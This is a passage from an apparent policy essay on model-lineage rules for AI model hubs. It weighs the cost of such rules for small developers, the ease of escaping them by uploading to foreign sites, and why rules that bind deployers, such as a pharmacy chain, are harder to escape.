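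Small developers have less time for paperwork, and Ajibode and colleagues found that time pressure already contributed to poor documentation. In their survey, 64% of publishers released only one to five models a year. Naming a parent model and attaching an automatic hash should take such a developer a few minutes per model. Secure training hardware would cost much more, so requiring it could push small developers out while barely affecting large labs.

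A developer can also avoid a site's rules by uploading the model to another site in a country without such rules. No national registry can prevent this, and blocking foreign sites would harm legitimate users too. Rules for deployers are harder to escape, because a pharmacy chain that downloads its model from a foreign site still has customers and premises at home. It could refuse to use any model without a lineage record, for the same reason it wouldn't buy pills from a supplier who couldn't name the manufacturer.
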